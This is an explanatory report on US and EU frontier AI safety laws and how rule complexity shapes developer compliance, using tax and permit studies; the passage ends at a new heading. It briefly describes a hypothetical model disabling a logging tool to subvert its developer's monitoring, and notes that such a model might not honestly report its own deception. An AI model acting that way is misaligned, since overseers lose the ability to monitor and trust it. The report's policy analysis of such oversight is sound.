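# How the complexity of AI safety rules affects whether developers comply

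## The rules frontier developers face and what complying with them means

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For years they decided for themselves how to guard against the worst things their models might do, until safety duties under the European Union's AI Act began to apply to them in August 2025. In September 2025 California became the first US state to enact a statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the law took effect in January 2026. Frontier AI safety laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

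Whether developers obey these laws depends partly on how legislators wrote them. A company has to work out whether a rule covers it and what the rule requires, and some rules make that much harder than others. When a rule is hard to apply, companies that want to comply can break it by mistake, and others can use the difficulty as an excuse for not complying.

### The four regimes

All four laws determine which developers they cover mainly by the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. *California SB 53* (2025), the statutory text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A company qualifies as a frontier developer once it starts a training run intending to use that much computing power, even if it has not finished a model. Most of the duties fall on "large"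 frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York and Illinois use the same two tests. The New York law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. It is also less fixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, notes in its comparison of the four regimes that the European AI Office, the supervisor inside the European Commission, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it.

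| Regime | Dates | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | Safety framework, report with each new model, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports, whistleblower protection | $1m per violation |
| EU, AI Act with Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions both ways | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, security, incident reports; under the Code also a safety framework and model reports | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
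| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, with a more detailed framework and a disclosure statement, but no whistleblower section | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly outside audit | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one |

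The three state laws target "catastrophic risk" and define it in almost the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

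The EU's term, "systemic risk", covers more than the American list. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it includes foreseeable negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice narrows this to four named risks, of which three resemble those on the American list and the fourth is harmful manipulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that no current US state law covers as many models, risks or kinds of harm as the EU regime.

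California requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and to review it at least once a year. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from using its models internally. After a serious safety event that meets the law's definition, it must file an incident report. The deadline for such reports differs between legal regimes.

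Smaller frontier developers need only publish a less detailed transparency report, report incidents, be honest about catastrophic risk, and treat whistleblowers fairly. The main penalty clause in each of the three state laws covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

The EU's AI Act imposes the duties, and companies can show they have met them by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. METR notes that Meta declined to sign and has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

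Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, order measures to reduce risk, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, with these formal powers held in reserve if the dialogues are not enough.

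Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original law in December 2025, but a bill introduced the following month replaced its text before the law's start date. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, legislators adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The remaining differences from California's law are mostly administrative. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and may write further rules.

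Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the yearly independent audit as the notable difference from the other two states' laws.

European fines can be much larger than California's. The European limit is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it rises with turnover above €500 million. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation regardless of company size, though one course of conduct might amount to several violations.

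### A rulebook that the developer writes

Under these laws, developers write the central rules themselves, which matters more for compliance than the thresholds or the fines. A large frontier developer in California must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and breaking that framework is a violation, just as failing to report an incident is. New York and Illinois copied the arrangement. Companies used to publish these frameworks voluntarily, and the laws have made them binding.

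The state laws do limit that choice, mainly by listing the subjects a framework must address. California lists ten, including the capability thresholds at which a model might pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, and the security of model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). The statute does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the mitigations must be.

A developer that makes a specific, useful promise can run a greater legal risk than one that makes a vague promise, even if both act the same way. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that gives a novice substantial help with a dangerous pathogen until outside testers confirm that the safeguards work. A second developer promises mitigations "appropriate to the risk". Both have addressed the topic. If both then release equally capable models with untested safeguards, the first has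 plainly broken its framework, while the second can argue that it has not.

New York's requirement is slightly stricter than California's. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Neither state requires a developer to get approval before changing its framework, but the developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

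Developers also have discretion over smaller matters. A developer's framework must explain how it decides that it has modified a model enough to require a new transparency report, so the developer helps define what triggers one of its own duties. California also lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule for its summaries of internal risk, which are otherwise due every three months. In New York, the state office must agree to the schedule.

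The European Code also requires each signatory to create, implement and update its own framework, under the first commitment as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, but it sets some minimum standards. According to METR, a signatory's security goal must at least cover insider threats and outside attackers other than states. A signatory must also justify to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. The Act itself imposes a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so a company with a weak framework cannot defend itself simply by pointing out that it followed that framework.

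There is a reasonable case for letting developers write the rules. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute study of the three state laws, John Bailey argues that lawmakers should begin by mandating transparency, because detailed prescriptions would fall behind such fast-moving technology. A legislature that fixed a list of dangerous capabilities in 2025 would probably have had to revise it by now, and developers know their models better than any legislator does.

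CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier SB 1047, which called for the ability to shut models down completely. Lawmakers also removed mandatory outside evaluation from the final versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

California's legislature recorded in the statute that the major developers were already voluntarily creating, using and publishing frameworks. If all of them publish one today, that is weak evidence of the law's effect, since most would probably have done so anyway. A change in what developers promise in their frameworks, or in how closely they keep to them, would be better evidence.

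### Paper compliance and substantive compliance

Paper compliance means producing every document a rule requires without changing how the company behaves, while substantive compliance means doing what the rule was written to achieve. For example, a developer complies only on paper if it publishes a framework describing careful tests before release and then releases models without running them.

The state laws require a large developer to follow its framework as well as publish it. Anyone can see whether a framework is online, but checking whether staff ran the tests it describes requires access to the company's records or employees. The Illinois audit will provide some of that access. METR points out, however, that the audit is procedural. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the required processes, including its own framework, but has no duty to judge whether the models are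 safe.

So a developer could keep every promise in its framework even if those promises are too weak. Whether that counts as substantive compliance depends on the law's purpose, which SB 53 does not make entirely clear. Its findings state an intent to create more transparency, and add that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". An honest account of weak precautions achieves transparency because it tells the public and the state the truth, but it fails to achieve safety, and the developer would not be fined for breaching its framework. Much of the disagreement over whether these laws work comes from people judging them by different aims.

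A company may fall short through honest error, when it tries to comply but misreads the rule or loses track of a deadline, or through evasion, when it understands the rule and looks for a way around it. Clearer drafting and guidance help with error but do little about evasion, which calls for a real chance of getting caught.

From outside, a good-faith mistake can be very hard to tell apart from motivated reasoning. One kind of reportable incident in California is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". An engineer might find a model disabling a logging tool during ordinary internal work. The safety team discusses it, decides that the risk has not materially increased, and files nothing. The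 team may have made a conscientious mistake, or it may have started from the answer it wanted, and the paperwork would look much the same in either case.

The laws make some allowance for honest error. In all three states, the ban on materially false or misleading statements does not apply to statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so a company that misses an incident report by honest mistake has still committed a violation, although the penalty depends on the violation's severity. The EU considers fault more generally when imposing fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider the provider's commitments under a code of practice when setting the amount.

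### What makes a rule complex

Rule complexity means how hard a body of rules is to apply. It depends on how many rules there are, what concepts they use, how they refer to one another, how vague they are, and how often they change. A body of rules can be complex in some of these ways but not others.

SB 53 is a short law, and most of these parts are easy to find in it. Its main chapter defines twelve terms, and the definitions depend on one another. To decide whether a harm is a reportable incident, a compliance officer may first have to decide whether it came from a catastrophic risk. That depends on whether a frontier model was involved, which depends on how much computing power was used to train the model, including any later training. Words such as "material", "reasonable" and "substantially" leave room for judgment at nearly every step.

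The definitions that decide who is covered may also change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. The legislature told it to aim for definitions that are simpler to apply, that a company can use before it begins training, and that outsiders can verify. Lawmakers evidently saw that it could become difficult to determine who is covered.

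Complexity is harder to measure than to describe. The usual shortcut is to count pages, but the finance researchers Jean-Edouard Colliard and Co-Pierre Georg have shown that this can be badly misleading. HEC Paris' *Why Longer Regulations Aren’t Necessarily More Complex* (2026) summarises their study of banking regulation. They used ideas from computer science to break regulations into component parts and build measures of complexity from them. They then compared these measures with a European Banking Authority survey that asked banks which rules cost them most.

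The number of rules accounted for 89% of what drove the differences in cost. Once the researchers controlled for the number of rules and concepts, a law's length explained almost nothing. This suggests that shortening a law without removing any obligations would save companies very little.

Large and medium-sized banks suffered more from the number of rules, and small banks more from the range of concepts. Colliard and Georg suggest that small banks are exempt from many reporting duties but still have to pay someone to work out what the rules mean. Similarly, a frontier developer below the $500 million threshold is exempt from most of the duties, but it has to understand the same definitions as OpenAI or Google to know that it is exempt.

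These results are a limited guide to compliance. The banks reported their own costs, and a bank has some reason to complain about regulation. More importantly, high costs don't necessarily mean violations, since every bank may obey an expensive rule. Counting rules and concepts also leaves out vagueness and the pace of change, both of which could matter a great deal for AI. The researchers don't treat complexity as simply bad, because detailed rules can be more precise, which lets policymakers fit them more closely to the risk.

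The state laws bind a developer to its own framework, so every firm commitment in that framework works as one more rule. Counting only the rules in the statute would therefore miss most of what a careful developer has to obey. Two companies under the same short law may face very different amounts of complexity, largely because of their own commitments, and a company can reduce that complexity by committing to less.

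### Why evidence from taxes, permits and privacy

Experience with AI rules is too limited to show on its own how complexity affects compliance. California's law has applied for eleven months, the EU has had its enforcement powers for four months, and the other two laws have not yet taken effect. There are also too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison to separate the effect of a rule's complexity from the effects of other differences between companies.

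Tax administration, environmental permitting and privacy law offer decades of experience and many more cases than frontier AI regulation, under rules that vary by place and change over time. Much like a frontier developer, a taxpayer or factory owner interprets the rules that apply to its own affairs and reports on itself to an authority that sees only part of what it does.

Frontier AI rules differ from tax and privacy rules mainly in that they cover fewer parties, and those parties have more money. Tax and privacy rules cover thousands or millions of parties, many of whom have never spoken to a lawyer. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", and the heaviest American duties fall on companies with at least half a billion dollars in revenue.

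Findings about confused taxpayers therefore probably overstate how often a large developer will misunderstand a rule, although good lawyers can help a company find gaps in the rules as well as avoid mistakes. Regulators could in principle examine every large developer closely, which no tax authority can do with every taxpayer. But a high average rate of compliance is much less reassuring for frontier AI than for taxes. A tax authority can tolerate a small share of people who do not pay, whereas if one of a handful of frontier developers ignores its safety framework, the others' compliance does not make up for it.

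## How complexity makes organisations that want to comply fail

A company that wants to obey a rule has to learn that the rule exists, work out what it requires, assign the work to a person or team, and finish it before the deadline. Complexity can make any of these steps fail, and the right remedy depends on which one failed. A company that misread a rule needs clearer guidance, while one that lost track of a deadline may only need a reminder.

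The most useful studies separate honest failure from evasion. Some look at cases where people lose their own money if they fail, and others change only how an authority explains a duty and then count how many more people comply.

### Learning that a rule exists

People should easily notice a new rule when the authority announces it and gives them time to read it. *Complex Tax Incentives* (Abeler and Jäger, 2015) tested this in a laboratory with 277 participants. Participants earned money by moving on-screen sliders to a set position, and they paid taxes or received subsidies depending on how many they moved. One group faced two tax rules and the other faced 22, but both systems were designed so that moving the same number of sliders earned the most money.

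In each of the next two rounds, both groups faced the same additional tax or subsidy and had four minutes to read it. The median participant in the simple system cut output by 17 sliders, which was the ideal response for someone who had started from the best choice. The median cut in the complex system was only 12 sliders.

Some participants ignored the new rule. In the complex system, 9.1% of choices stayed the same as in the previous round, against 0.6% in the simple system. The people who didn't change their choices also decided much faster than the others, so they probably ignored the rule rather than reading it carefully and judging it irrelevant. Abeler and Jäger found no sign that participants noticed large tax changes more reliably than small ones. If that holds more widely, organisations could overlook an important rule in a long rulebook about as easily as a trivial one.

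Nine per cent is still a small minority, and these were individuals with a few minutes and no adviser. Ignoring the tax also broke no law and only lowered their pay.

OpenAI or Google could overlook a single commitment in its own safety framework much more easily than it could fail to hear about SB 53. The risk grows because each revision of the framework can add more commitments, and an engineer who joined after the last revision may never have read it.

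### Working out what a rule requires

Many companies fail to claim money they are entitled to under tax rules. Before a reform in 2017, a US company that made a loss could usually set it against profits from earlier years and get an immediate refund, or save it to reduce tax on future profits. The refund was usually worth more. In one example, a company with a $100 loss and a 35% tax rate could get a $35 refund immediately or wait two years for a deduction worth $30.60 in today's money.

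*The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (Zwick, 2021) examined 1.2 million cases between 1998 and 2011 in which a US company was eligible for a refund for tax losses. Companies claimed the refund in only 37% of cases. In 2008 and 2009, during a deep recession, they claimed $68 billion of the $124 billion available, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Zwick works. Many of those that did not claim gave up more than 30% of the refund's value. Evasion cannot explain these results, because a company gains nothing by failing to collect its own money.

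Whether a company claimed the refund depended heavily on who prepared its tax return. Certified public accountants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to claim it for a client than preparers without a professional licence. The gap could arise because good companies hire good accountants, so Zwick followed the same companies as they switched preparers. He also separately examined cases where the old preparer had died or moved away, so the company had not chosen to switch. The estimates were similar.

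For the largest companies, the quality of the preparer made no difference, presumably because they all had expert advisers or their own tax departments. Yet they claimed refunds less often than companies at the 90th percentile of size. Zwick offers suggestive evidence that other parts of the tax code affected whether a refund was worth having. Among the largest companies, those paying the alternative minimum tax, a parallel tax calculation that limited the use of deductions, were 20 percentage points less likely to claim. Some public companies' financial statements also suggested that a claim could lead to audit costs larger than the benefit.

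So large companies may have understood the refund and decided not to claim it. Expert advice can help a company understand a rule, but one rule can still make another less attractive to follow. Similarly, the frontier AI laws ban misleading statements, which gives a cautious developer a reason to describe its safety tests in less detail.

Refunds are optional, so they are only indirect evidence about duties. The Dutch study *Firms' Compliance with Complex Regulations* (Mendoza, Dekker and Wielhouwer, 2016) looked at actual violations, using official data on 602 financial intermediaries. These firms work under long, technical rules that change often. Those that saw the complexity as fair, meaning that it did not create needless difficulties, tended to know the rules better, and firms that knew the rules better had fewer violations. The researchers concluded that a sense of fairness motivates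 firms to learn the rules, which then helps them comply.

The data fit that account, but they don't rule out the reverse. Firms may find the rules less unfair once they have mastered them, or resent them more after trouble with the regulator. Even so, the study suggests that firms under the same rulebook can differ in how much effort they put into understanding it, partly because of what they think of it. Counts of rules and concepts don't capture this difference.

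*Complexity and Distributive Fairness Interact in Affecting Compliance Behavior* (Bellemare, Deversi and Englmaier, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment that supports the idea that attitudes affect how people respond to complexity. Participants paid an income tax that went either to a charity with a good moral case or to a dubious one. Complexity significantly increased non-compliance when the money seemed wasted, but barely affected it when the money went to the good cause.

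This seriously qualifies the claim that complexity by itself makes willing people fail. In Bellemare and colleagues' experiment, most filing mistakes did not look strategic, but the confusion they created seems to have given an excuse to people who had little wish to pay. Complexity may therefore reduce compliance most where people already doubt that a rule is worthwhile. California's main duties resemble what the large developers were already doing voluntarily, so their staff probably see the point of most of them. They may not see the point of a form that requires facts they have already sent to someone else.

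### Giving the work to the right people

Water pollution permits show how a duty can go wrong as it passes between organisations. Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant with its own permit regularly tests what it discharges and reports the results, usually to a state agency. The state transfers the report to a national Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) database, which automatically compares the results with the permit's limits.

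A site can be in "significant noncompliance", the official label for serious violations, without discharging anything it shouldn't. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lists both reports more than 30 days late and discharges above the permitted limit as violations of this kind. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2021), a review by the US Congress's audit office, notes that missing discharge reports are the leading reason sites get the label.

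Some of those sites had done nothing wrong. If a state sends a report with a code that the national database does not recognise, the database rejects the report and flags the site for failing to file, even though the plant manager tested the water, filed on time and has never dealt with the office that made the mistake.

Missing paperwork can also hide real pollution. A site that files no report may be clean or may be withholding bad results, and the EPA's automatic check cannot distinguish the two cases. This is the argument for treating late reports as serious violations, even though many are probably harmless.

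The EPA set out to halve the rate of significant noncompliance, and the rate fell from 20.3% in fiscal year 2018 to 9.3% in 2023, according to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. Much of the work was assistance. The agency held 45 webinars, mostly on common problems at small wastewater plants, gave direct technical support to 73 small systems, and published tips on filing discharge reports correctly. It also met individual states more than 600 times about the problem and worked with several on data transfer. None of the agency's examples involved simplifying the permits.

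The effect of help on this fall can't be separated from the effect of punishment, because the EPA was also fining polluters, including one chemical company that was fined $2.4 million. GAO also warned in 2021 that it was uncertain whether the early improvement came from better behaviour or better data. In Oregon, for instance, the share of permits with their data in the national system rose from about 20% to almost 90% in two years. Only two of the 17 states the EPA had recently assessed met its expectations for accurate and complete data.

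But if much of the fall did come from better data, that would support the idea that many apparent violations were administrative failures, and it would also mean that the rivers improved much less than the numbers did.

Frontier AI laws have a similar chain, mostly inside one company. An engineer notices something, a safety team assesses it, a lawyer decides whether it meets the legal definition, and someone sends a report to the state. Discharge reports under water permits are due on a schedule, so an authority can see when one is missing. But an AI incident report is due only after an incident, so if a report gets stuck between two teams, the state sees the same thing as in a month without incidents. The regular summaries of risk from internal use that California requires are closer to discharge reports, since the state can notice when one is missing.

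### Doing it on time

The best evidence on deadlines comes from a nationwide experiment that De Neve, Imbert and colleagues helped Belgium's tax authority run, reported in *How to Improve Tax Compliance?* (2020). While the tax law stayed the same, the authority randomly sent some taxpayers the old letters and others a shorter version that made the required action and the deadline stand out. Some of the shorter letters also warned about penalties, and others appealed to social norms or to the public services that taxes pay for.

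| Letter | Taxpayers | Complied after the old letter | Effect of simpler letter | Further effect of a warning | Further effect of a moral appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax bill | 1,216,317 | 72.8% paid within 60 days | +0.5 points | +0.5 points | −0.1 points (no clear effect) |
| Reminder to late payers | 229,751 | 44.7% paid within 14 days | +10.2 points | +1.2 points | −0.7 points |
| Reminder to late filers | 148,925 | 31.7% filed within 21 days | +2.6 points | +2.8 points | Not tested |

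Simplification helped most with the payment reminder, which had been the worst letter. The old version was long and technical, scattered the essential instructions across the page, and included information that only the tax authority needed. The old tax bill was already fairly clear, and simplifying it achieved little. This pattern is what one would expect if confusing letters were causing people to miss the deadline, although the recipients also differed, since only late payers got the reminder.

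The simpler reminder had little effect on people who nearly always pay or who were very likely to default. It mainly helped those in between. It also worked better for taxpayers with children, who, the researchers suggest, may find it harder to keep track of deadlines. The people it helped seem to have been willing to pay but hadn't got round to it.

Moral appeals had no effect on compliance or slightly reduced it. In a fourth experiment, the tax authority showed some online filers a chart of government spending before they filed. They learned more about public spending and valued it more, but they didn't report more income. If people fail to comply because they are confused or busy, it makes sense that telling them why taxes matter wouldn't help much.

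The effect of the simpler reminder shrank once the authority began sending registered letters, seizing income and using bailiffs. The gap between the two groups fell from about 10 points after 14 days to 6.9 after 30 days and 1 point after 180 days. Most of the people who paid early because of the clearer letter would have paid eventually, but only after the authority had spent money chasing them.

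The new reminders were still worth far more than they cost. Designing and printing them cost about €80,000, and De Neve and colleagues put the benefits at €3.86 million in extra revenue and savings on enforcement. The authority pursued debts above a confidential threshold more aggressively. By comparing people just above and just below that threshold, they estimated that enforcement cost €0.31 for each extra euro raised, compared with about €0.05 for simpler reminders.

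Clear letters may still depend on enforcement. De Neve and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond to a reminder partly because they expect something worse to follow. The study is also much weaker evidence about simplifying the law itself, because it changed only how the authority explained an existing duty.

An improvement that mostly makes people comply sooner would be worth more for AI incident reports than it was for Belgian tax bills. The treasury lost fairly little when someone paid three months late, but a warning that a model has escaped its developer's control, or has helped someone carry out an attack, loses much of its value if it arrives three months after the event.

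### When simpler rules also make cheating easier

France went further than Belgium and simplified the duties themselves. From 2006 to 2015, self-employed people there could pay tax under a standard regime with full accounts or under a simplified one with lighter reporting. In 2009 the government added a third option, which replaced income tax and social contributions with a single flat tax on revenue and required the least reporting. Only people with revenue below a ceiling could use the two simpler regimes.

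A large cluster of people reported revenue just under the ceilings, according to a summary on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy by the researchers who studied these regimes. These people seem to have changed what they reported rather than worked less. Suspiciously round numbers were more common near the ceilings, especially in the simplest regime. In couples where both partners were self-employed, the lower earner's reported revenue rose as the higher earner approached the limit, which suggests that some couples were moving income between them on paper.

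The researchers estimated that people near the ceilings under-reported their revenue by roughly €800 to €1,200 in the simplified regime and €1,400 to €1,800 in the simplest one. They also estimated that people valued having less paperwork at €49 to €70 a year in the simplified regime and €342 to €495 in the simplest. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is hidden revenue and the second is the value of time and trouble saved. But both rose as the regime became simpler, so people liked simplicity both because it reduced paperwork and because it let them hide revenue. The estimates leave out possible benefits, such as people starting to pay tax because it had become easy.

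The Belgian and French results are compatible because Belgium removed clutter from its letters and kept every check on taxpayers, while France gave up some of the information it could have used to catch people. A regulator that shortens an AI incident form by removing duplicate questions is doing something similar to what Belgium did. One that stops asking for risk assessment results is closer to the French case, because it reduces developers' work but also makes them harder to check.

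### What carries over to frontier developers

The cost of legal work can keep a small business from complying, but it hardly matters to a large frontier developer. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of AI system. That estimate does not cover the duties on frontier models, which may well cost more. Still, €400,000 is about a tenth of one per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, a large developer could easily pay it.

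A developer that can afford lawyers may still fail to comply because the lawyers don't know what the engineers are doing. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running its biological weapons tests on the final version of every new model. The safety team runs the tests on Monday. On Thursday the engineers train the model a little further to fix an unrelated problem, and on Friday the company releases it. The company has now broken its framework, although everyone meant to comply. The lawyers have a test report with the right model name on it, and the engineers don't know that the framework applies to small changes.

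More frequent releases would make this kind of failure more likely. For every significant update, staff have to decide whether it is big enough to need a new transparency report. A company that releases a model once a year can hold a meeting to decide, but staff at a company that updates its models every few weeks have to make the decision repeatedly, often while a competitor is about to release something. They may come to rely on a rough habit, such as treating any update without a new name as minor.

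Staff turnover could add to the problem, because a successor has only the text of a commitment, while the person who wrote it usually knows what it was supposed to mean. Zwick's results give some support for this, since the same company became more or less likely to claim its refund when a different person prepared its taxes. But that effect disappeared among the largest companies, so big organisations may be able to protect themselves by spreading the knowledge across a department.

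There is little public evidence on how often any of this happens at frontier developers. These three risks follow from how the laws work and from what has gone wrong elsewhere, but they are not established causes of violations. A company that rushed a release past its own safety tests could also use them as an excuse.

The tax and permit studies suggest that a rich, expert organisation is unlikely to be completely unaware of a law. It could misread the law, mainly where definitions depend on judgement. The most likely honest failures are probably routine administrative mistakes, such as one team assuming that another had sent the report, or nobody noticing that a deadline had started running.

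### Whether AI tools will make complex rules cheap to follow

The obvious response for AI developers is to give compliance work to AI. If software can read every rule and check every model against it, the complexity of the rules may not matter much.

Marino and Lane argue that automating compliance is inevitable, because AI systems are becoming too large and change too often for human staff to keep up. They propose software in which an "Inspector" finds each violation of the rules in an AI system and a "Mechanic" fixes it, repeating until the system passes. For example, if the Inspector found that a training dataset contained more errors than the EU's AI Act allows for certain systems, the Mechanic would clean the data and the Inspector would check it again.

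Marino and Lane propose a design and a plan for testing it, and they acknowledge how demanding it would be. The Inspector would need up-to-date information on every aspect of the AI system that could affect compliance. That information would have to be reliable even when it came from outside suppliers, and they note that verifying it without direct access is still an open problem. The worst mistake would be to clear a system that breaks the rules, because then nobody would try to fix it.

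Tax software offers a rough test of the broader claim, since many Americans have used it for years. In *Rising Income Tax Complexity*, Benzarti and Wallossek (2023) surveyed 796 US taxpayers about how long they spent filing. People who filed their own taxes spent 4.4 hours on average. They spent half of that time using the software, 1.4 hours looking for forms and receipts, and 0.8 hours learning about tax law. Even people who paid a professional spent 3.5 hours.

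The survey shows that finding the facts takes a good deal of work even when a program does the calculations. It doesn't show that software failed to save time, because it didn't compare the results with the same people filing by hand. The respondents also came from an online panel and may be unusually comfortable with technology.

The tax code also kept growing. Benzarti and Wallossek found that its word count rose by about 70% over the 17 years for which their average respondent had been filing. Software probably didn't cause this, and word counts are a poor measure of complexity, as the research on banking rules found. But legislators could plausibly worry less about adding rules once software can do the extra work. AI tools might then make each rule easier to follow without making the whole rulebook any easier to follow.

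Today's AI models can do far more than tax software. They can read a law, search a company's records and draft a report, so they could probably prevent many of the mundane failures. A tool that compares each planned release with the company's framework could have detected that the model in the earlier example had changed after its tests. It could also remind the person responsible about a deadline, as the Belgian letters did.

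An AI model would help less when nobody has recorded the relevant facts, or when the rule depends on a word like "material". The model can produce an opinion on whether an incident materially increased catastrophic risk, and a good argument for the opposite opinion if asked. The company still has to decide which to accept, so one that wants to avoid reporting could use the model to produce a better excuse.

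Another problem is specific to frontier AI, because California's reportable incidents include a model's deception of its developer. If the developer uses that model to search its logs for such incidents, it is relying on the model to report its own deception. For that duty at least, the developer would need people or a separate system to check the logs.

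## How vague wording and self-classification let firms escape a rule

If a rule is vaguely worded, a company that wants to avoid it can choose the least demanding interpretation. Many laws also rely on self-classification, so a company can escape a rule by deciding that the rule doesn't apply to it.

Self-classification is usually harder to detect than the exploitation of vague wording. A company that interprets a vague duty in its own favor still tends to publish something outsiders can dispute, but if it decides the duty does not apply, it publishes nothing, and outsiders may never learn that it made a decision.

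### Why vague rules can produce too much care as well as too little

A vague rule can make companies careless, but it can also make them too careful, as Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. Under a law that requires "reasonable" safety testing, for example, a company might have to pay for all the harm its product causes if a court finds its testing unreasonable, and nothing otherwise. The company has to decide how much to test before it knows how much the court will require.

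A company that might escape liability has less reason to prevent harm. If it has a 40% chance of paying nothing, it can ignore 40% of the harm that more testing would prevent. But more testing also makes a court more likely to excuse the company from all liability, which gives it a reason to test more than it should.

In mathematical terms, let x be the amount of care a company takes, c(x) the cost of that care, H(x) the expected harm, and p(x) the chance that a court holds the company liable. The best amount of care for society, x*, minimises c(x) + H(x). The company minimises c(x) + p(x)H(x) instead. Starting from x*, it gains by taking slightly more care if:

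−p′(x*) · H(x*) > [1 − p(x*)] · [−H′(x*)]

Whether a company takes enough care depends on two amounts. The first is how much a little more care would reduce the chance of liability, multiplied by the full bill. The second is the harm that the extra care would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the company would not have had to pay for it. If the second amount is larger, the company takes too little care.

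The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, show one case of each. Thorough testing is best for society in both because it has the lowest combined cost of testing and harm.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Combined cost | Strict court: chance of liability | Strict court: company's expected cost | Lenient court: chance of liability | Lenient court: company's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
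| Basic | 1 | 12 | 13 | 95% | 12.4 | 30% | 4.6 |
| Thorough | 4 | 6 | 10 | 60% | 7.6 | 20% | 5.2 |
| Exhaustive | 6 | 5 | 11 | 10% | 6.5 | 10% | 6.5 |

With the strict court, the company chooses exhaustive testing. The extra testing costs $2 million and prevents only $1 million of harm, but it cuts the company's expected damages from $3.6 million to $0.5 million. With the lenient court, the company chooses basic testing, which saves $3 million compared with thorough testing and adds only $2.4 million to its expected damages, although the expected harm rises by $6 million. If a clear rule required thorough testing, the company would comply, because it would pay $4 million for the testing and owe no damages.

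Calfee and Craswell found that companies may take the wrong amount of care even if a court is as likely to set the standard too high as too low. In one version of their model, companies are most likely to take too little care when the right amount would reduce the risk of an accident almost to zero. This may well apply to catastrophic AI risk, since a good safety programme should make a catastrophe very unlikely.

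The prediction that companies will take too much care also depends on how much a liable company has to pay. California caps its fine at $1 million per violation. If the company in the example faced a single fine of that size instead of damages, it would choose basic testing with either court. The fine alone gives a developer little reason to take extra care, though bad publicity or private lawsuits could make a violation much more expensive.

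Companies don't always benefit from vagueness. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) describes a model in which more uncertainty harms companies if larger violations are more likely to lead to enforcement. A developer that expects the state to pursue the worst offenders may therefore want clearer rules. Both models are theoretical, though, and assume that companies have some idea of how likely enforcement is. A developer can only guess at that likelihood under a law less than a year old.

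### How companies get round precise rules

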